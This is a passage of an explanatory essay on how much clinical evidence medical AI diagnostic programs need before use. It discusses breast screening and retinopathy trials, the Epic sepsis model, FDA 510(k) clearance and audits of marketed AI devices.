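| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although news reports, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), described a 12% reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise, and AI narrowly passed that test.

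The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, consistent with the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Radiologists using AI therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

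Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Many of the other 65 or so may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, in which case AI found them earlier. Some may be overdiagnosed, and chance could account for part of the gap. Sensitivity in this trial is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it rises whichever explanation is right. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the 338 cancers found at screening would have raised it to 78%.

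It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those in situ, whereas the older software had mainly increased the detection of DCIS. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, not as tested differences.

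Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. If so, the trial is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it will save lives. The clearest gain was a 44% drop in radiologists' reading workload.

The older and newer software may have produced different results partly because they were used differently. Like the British trial, MASAI compared AI with two radiologists, but it also used the AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram. Nobody has shown how the older software would have performed in that role in Sweden, or how the newer program would perform as an extra aid for a single American radiologist. A radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also noted that MASAI tested one program with one type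 of mammography machine, used moderately to highly experienced readers, and did not assess cost-effectiveness.

Later trials are testing other ways of using AI. England launched one in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In Sweden's ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI program picked out women with clear mammograms but a high estimated risk of breast cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. This supports scanning the women the program selects, but it doesn't show that the program selects them better than a simpler measure, such as breast density, would.

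### How many programs reached a trial

Few of the programs from the 2000s were tested in any trial. Garg and colleagues (2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials of computer systems that advised doctors about individual patients. Of these, 97 measured whether doctors performed better, for example by ordering the right tests.

| What the system did | Trials in which doctors performed better |
|---|---|
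| Helped with diagnosis | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Reminded doctors of care that was due | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Helped to manage a known disease | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| Advised on drugs or doses | 19 of 29 (66%) |

The overall success rate of 64% is therefore a poor guide to diagnostic programs, which were only a tenth of the trials. A reminder that a patient is due for a vaccination, by contrast, needs hardly any diagnostic accuracy, and the doctor has little reason to disagree with it. Still, ten trials are too few to show that diagnostic systems did worse, because the 95% interval for 4 successes out of 10 runs from 12% to 74%.

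Patients' health improved in only 7 of the 52 trials that measured it. This doesn't prove that the systems in the other 45 trials were useless, because many trials that are big enough to detect a change in doctors' behaviour are too small to detect its effect on patients. Still, it means that better decisions by doctors aren't enough evidence of better health.

Garg and colleagues also found that systems that prompted doctors automatically improved their performance in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that doctors had to open themselves. Performance improved in 74% of trials run by the system's developers, but in only 28% of trials run by others. Developers may train users better and fix problems faster, or they may be more inclined to find and publish good results. In either case, a hospital that buys a program would have a success rate closer to 28%, since the developers won't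 be on its wards.

Lisboa and Taktak (2006) reviewed neural networks for cancer diagnosis and prognosis. They found 396 studies, of which 27 (7%) were clinical trials, randomised or not. The networks brought some benefit to health care in 21 of the 27 trials and none in the other six, and no trial found that a network made care worse. The 78% success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers probably put their most promising networks into trials, and "clinical trial" can include a study of accuracy in new patients. There was no trial from which to judge the networks in the other 369 studies.

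Trials have since become more common. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, many of them testing deep networks that read medical images. The main result was positive in 70 (81%). Most of these results concerned how much disease doctors found or how well they diagnosed it. Most of the trials took place at a single centre, and Han and colleagues thought publication bias was likely. Many of the trials were in gastroenterology, where a typical program points out polyps during a colonoscopy. Randomisation gives much stronger evidence that such a program helped doctors find more polyps, but finding more polyps prevents cancer only if some of the extra ones would have become cancerous.

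## How much evidence deployment requires

How much testing a program needs depends on how a hospital plans to use it. If a doctor still reads every image, many of the program's mistakes will do no harm. If the program sends patients home by itself, some will go home with an undiagnosed disease.

### One program, three uses

A hospital can have a program check images that a doctor also reads (a second reader), pick out the images that a doctor should read (triage), or decide alone. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 people have a disease. The program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, while the doctor has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Their mistakes are unrelated, and the doctor reads as carefully with the program as without it.

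| Who decides | Diseased people missed | Healthy people referred | Images the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no screening) | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor alone | 100 | 475 | 10,000 |
| Second reader (refer if either raises an alarm) | 10 | about 1,380 | 10,000 |
| Triage (refer if both raise an alarm) | 140 | about 50 | 1,400 |
| Program alone | 50 | 950 | 0 |

Triage misses more disease than the doctor alone, even though the program is more sensitive than the doctor, because a patient is referred only if both the program and the doctor flag them. A triage program therefore needs very high sensitivity. At 99% sensitivity, the number missed would fall to 104. Specificity matters less, since false alarms mostly give the doctor more to read.

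When the program decides alone, nobody catches its errors. Whether 950 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens next, which might be a painless eye examination or an operation. The evidence needed also depends on the alternative to the program. In a clinic with no doctor to read the images, the program would find 450 cases that would otherwise be missed, or 300 if its true sensitivity were only 60%. Such a clinic can accept a rough estimate of sensitivity, but a hospital with a good doctor needs a precise one, because at 60% the program would miss twice as many cases as the doctor.

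A study is good enough for a particular use if it shows that the program would do better than the care it replaces. Whether the program would do better depends on how much harm an error does, how likely someone is to catch it, and what care patients would get otherwise.

### Diabetic retinopathy, from stored photographs to clinics

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is the best-supported use of a diagnostic program from this period. Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* that the disease often causes no symptoms until a late stage, and that early treatment greatly reduces the risk of severe sight loss. Showing that a program finds more cases is therefore strong evidence that it can help patients.

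Gulshan and colleagues tested their 2016 network on two collections of photographs. The larger came from EyePACS, an American screening network that had also supplied training images, though the training and test images did not overlap. The other, Messidor-2, came from three French hospitals. The AUC was about 0.99 on both.

The main analysis left out 1,158 of the 9,946 eligible EyePACS photographs (12%) because they were too poor to grade. A clinic can't leave these patients out, and would usually refer them. When the team counted ungradable photographs as needing referral, specificity at the lower threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, more than doubling the false-alarm rate. There is little evidence about this problem in the Messidor-2 results, since only three of the 1,748 photographs were ungradable.

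In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) tried to rebuild the network from its published description. The original code and training images were not public, so they trained on other EyePACS photographs, each with a single grade instead of several. Their version had an AUC of 0.951 on EyePACS photographs and 0.853 on Messidor-2. At the threshold for high sensitivity, it missed 18% of the diseased cases in Messidor-2, compared with 4% for the original.

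Voets and colleagues did not think this invalidated the 2016 findings, and they were right. They had tested a different network, trained on different labels, and their Messidor-2 grades were for whole patients instead of single images. The original developers also told them that training on a single source could make a network fit that source's cameras and patients too closely. The attempt shows that one network's accuracy can't be assumed for another built in the same way, so a company that follows the 2016 method still has to test its own product.

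The first thorough test in ordinary clinics involved a different program, IDx-DR. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers had finalised the program before the trial began. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the program. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina's layers. An independent reading centre used these to decide who had more than mild disease.

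The program found 173 of the 198 people with the disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8 to 91.2) and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The true sensitivity may still be below target, because the interval extends below 85%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on stored photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to the better reference standard, the less experienced photographers and a more realistic mix of patients.

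The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in only one of the 25 people the program missed. After a negative result, the recommendation is to screen again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, so many of the others would get another chance to be diagnosed. The program also gave no result for 33 people because their images were poor. Ten of them had the disease and would be safe only if the clinic referred them.

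The care these patients would otherwise get is often poor. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. If half of 100 people with the disease see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, about 37 get a diagnosis. A program in the primary care clinic could find 87 if all 100 are photographed. This comparison favors the program, because some of the people it refers will never see the specialist, but it shows why a sensitivity of 87% can be good enough here.

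*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, that tested part of this argument. Every young person in the group offered screening by an autonomous AI program in the diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those whom staff referred to an eye doctor. Completing an examination is a step towards better sight, but the trial did not measure sight.

### Google's program in Thailand

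Google's system had also done well on stored retinal photographs from Thai patients before it reached clinics in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reported that the system had a sensitivity of 97% for disease needing referral, compared with 74% for human graders, on 25,326 gradable images from the national screening programme.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics, which were much less orderly than the collection of images. The program required sharp photographs, which nurses often could not take in those conditions, and it rejected about a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images might have to travel to a specialist on another day. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness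 AI fell short in real-life tests*, each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many people a clinic could screen.

In a position paper, Pennestrì (2025) lists a slow internet connection among the failures that wider external validation would have revealed beforehand. That seems wrong, because running a program on stored images, from any number of hospitals, will not reveal a slow connection, and someone has to try the program in a clinic to find the problem.

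The program's accuracy caused fewer problems than its workflow. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports its use on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for regional retina specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so patients never depended on the program alone. By Google's own count, the program has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. That figure doesn't show how many of those patients got the right result and treatment, which a hospital still needs to know.

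### Other companies' retinal programs

Evidence for IDx-DR or Google's network is weak evidence about competing algorithms. In 2021, Lee and colleagues published a test of seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. All seven were tested on the same patients, so easier cases can't explain the gap. The published results did not identify which company had made each algorithm, so a hospital could not use them to choose a product.

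A larger British test was more encouraging. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Owen and their colleagues (2025) invited 25 companies with systems approved for sale in Europe, and eight took part. They ran the systems on 1.2 million images from one of the most diverse screening programmes in England (AOP, *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms*, 2025). The eight systems had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease and performed similarly across groups of patients. Companies that expected to do badly had reason to decline, so the results may not apply to the other 17 companies' systems.

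The researchers recommended using the systems for triage, which suits a country that already has trained graders. In an earlier English study of 30,405 screening visits, a commercial program called EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral but cleared only 54% of the others. It could still halve graders' workload, because they would check only the people it flagged. If the program decided referrals alone, nearly half of the people without referable disease would go to an eye clinic unnecessarily.

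### A sepsis model that spread before an independent test

Hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model with much less public evidence. It is a prediction tool rather than a diagnostic program, and every 15 minutes it estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis from their electronic record. Epic, which also sells the record system, had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals before Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021.

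An external validation of Epic's sepsis model used records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to its customers. At a cut-off within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct, so doctors would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not promptly received antibiotics.

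Epic replied that hospitals should tune the sepsis model before using it. A hospital that gets too many alerts can raise the cut-off, but the model will then miss even more cases, and an AUC of 0.63 leaves little room for a good compromise. The test covered only one hospital, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. Even so, sepsis can kill within days, so missing a case is far more dangerous than missing mild retinopathy, which the next annual screening may find.

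The model only advised doctors and nurses, so in principle they would catch its errors. To do that, they would have to keep looking for sepsis in patients without an alert while answering seven false alerts for each correct one.

### What regulators required in the 2010s

Most diagnostic programs reached the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to it. This means the new product has the same purpose, and any technical differences don't make it less safe or effective. The FDA may ask for performance data, but it does not require new clinical evidence for every product.

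The weakness is that a predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an older device. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that about a third of AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI. Small differences can therefore accumulate over a long chain of devices, leading to a product quite unlike the last one with good clinical evidence.

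Two other routes require more evidence. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. Premarket approval is the strictest route, usually for devices that could cause serious injury. The first mammography software went through premarket approval, so even this route did not guarantee that a program would help in practice.

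The FDA created a new category for IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018, according to its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. It required, among other things, a description of the patients and clinics in which the manufacturer tested the device. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reports that later retinal programs could name IDx-DR as their predicate and use the 510(k) procedure. This spreads a good standard if the FDA asks them for a similar trial, but the results for the seven algorithms suggest how misleading it could be to accept similarity to IDx-DR alone.

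In Europe, a product needed a CE mark, which indicates that it meets the legal requirements for sale. Until 2021, the Medical Devices Directive set those requirements. Manufacturers of products in the lowest risk class could declare their own compliance. For higher classes, a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national government, checked the manufacturer's documents. These had to include a clinical evaluation, but the manufacturer could often rely on published studies of a similar device.

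Under the directive, much diagnostic software fell into the lowest risk class or the one above it. The regulation that replaced the directive put most of this software into higher classes. Europe also had no public collection of evidence summaries like the FDA's, so a hospital could not easily find out how a CE-marked product had been tested.

The Epic model would not appear in either record. The company supplied it as part of its health record software, without FDA clearance, so a stricter 510(k) procedure alone would not have affected it.

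### What audits of marketed products found

Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Of these, 668 had gone through the 510(k) procedure. Nearly half of the summaries (323) gave no study design, and only 166 reported a sensitivity. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had results on patient outcomes. Where a summary gave a sample size, the median was 300.

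*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) cites a later review of 903 devices up to August 2024. The review found no clinical performance study for 24% of the devices, and only 2% of the studies it did find were randomised trials. The article also reports that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This is a warning sign, though companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways.

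The newest and largest count is by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, they linked 34 (2.5%) to registered trials, 12 of which had posted results. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in only three.

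The title claims more than the method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss a trial that began after clearance or one that a hospital ran independently. They found only three trials for 1,059 radiology devices, which is probably a large undercount. The list also includes scanners that use AI to sharpen an image, for which a trial measuring deaths would make little sense. Even if the true number of devices with trials, across all types, were ten times the number found, it would be 340, or a quarter of the total, and most devices would still lack such evidence.

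These audits cover only public evidence. The FDA may have received studies that the summaries leave out, but hospitals can't weigh studies they can't see. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026) concludes that clearance certifies similarity to a predicate device, not clinical benefit.

### Trials first, or evidence in proportion to risk

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a device should be considered ready only when it has shown a lasting benefit to patients. The American experience with mammography software supports their argument. Requiring a trial before a product becomes routine is much easier than withdrawing the product afterwards.

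The main objection to requiring such trials is that they can take so long that the delay harms patients more than the added certainty helps them. Suppose 1% of people who have ordinary retinal screening lose their sight within five years, and a program would reduce this to 0.8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 35,000 people in each group. By the time it ended, the manufacturer would probably have replaced the program. Meanwhile, sub-Saharan Africa has 2.5 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with a world average of 37.5, according to Cleland and colleagues.

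Large trials are possible; MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women. Such trials are most valuable where finding more disease may not help patients, as with slow-growing breast cancers. For retinopathy, doctors already know that treatment works, so a good accuracy trial in clinics and evidence that patients get treated can be enough.

That judgement fits the second position, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* supports, that the evidence should be in proportion to the risks of what a program does and where it is used. A program that outlines a kidney for a radiologist to correct can reach the market after modest tests, while one that rules out sepsis by itself would need a trial. Regulators can then keep the strictest requirements for the programs that could do the most harm.

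In practice, the risk categories can be too broad to match evidence to risk. Lin and colleagues recorded all 691 devices as class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, even though a second reader and a program that decides alone pose very different risks. The use can also change after clearance. If a radiologist starts to skip the images that a "second reader" has left unmarked, the radiologist is using the program for triage, but the evidence for it comes from a safer use. Proportionate rules work only if the regulator specifies the use narrowly and someone checks that hospitals keep to it. Guidelines offer limited help, since López Medina and colleagues found that only 11.4% of the evaluation frameworks they examined matched validation to the intended use.

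### Testing after release

Pennestrì wants regulators to require external tests at several sites, followed by continuous monitoring like that used for drug safety. Monitoring could detect a loss of accuracy when a hospital's scanners or patients change. A hospital that had compared the sepsis model's alerts with its own patients' diagnoses could have discovered the problem without waiting for a published study.

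Monitoring begins only after patients are at risk, and diagnostic errors are harder to notice than drug side effects such as a rash. When a program misses a cancer, the patient goes home reassured, and a doctor who finds the tumour a year later may never connect it with the program. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), which concerned only 36 of the 691 devices. Some of the other 655 probably contributed to wrong diagnoses that nobody reported.

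To detect missed cases, a hospital must establish the true diagnosis in at least a sample of the patients the program cleared. The hospital, rather than the manufacturer, pays for this every year. Such monitoring is a sensible condition for keeping a program in use, but it can't replace testing before release when a missed case could be fatal.

### Were most papers only feasibility studies?

Many researchers can reply that none of this applies to them, because they were testing whether a method could work and never proposed using it on patients. This description is often fair. Health Imaging's *A majority of AI studies don’t adequately validate methods* reports that the review of 516 imaging studies from 2018 described nearly all of them as feasibility studies. It also makes sense to run a cheap test before an expensive one.

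The papers' own claims weaken the defence. Only seven of the 81 papers in Nagendran and colleagues' review suggested that doctors could already use the network. But three-quarters of the abstracts described it as comparable to clinicians or better, and most of the papers did not call for prospective work. A reader could easily mistake such a paper for evidence that the network was ready for clinical use.

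These figures come from a selected group of studies near the end of the period, and there seems to be no comparable count for the 2000s. Some papers from that decade did recommend clinical use. The İzmir team, for example, proposed that family doctors use its prostate network to decide where to send patients.

Follow-up studies were rare, although one would expect many if most papers were first steps. Retinal screening did better than most fields. In Cleland and colleagues' review of 81 retinal studies from poorer countries, 43 tested a program on entirely separate data, but only two examined cost-effectiveness. The reviewers also found little evidence on whether AI improved patients' health.

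Two retinal papers show that authors could choose how much to claim. *Automated Identification of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Deep Learning* (2017) reported an AUC of 0.94 on Messidor-2. It concluded that the program could be used to screen patients, and that using it worldwide could drastically reduce sight loss. A year earlier, Gulshan and colleagues had reported a higher AUC on the same dataset but had only called for more research.
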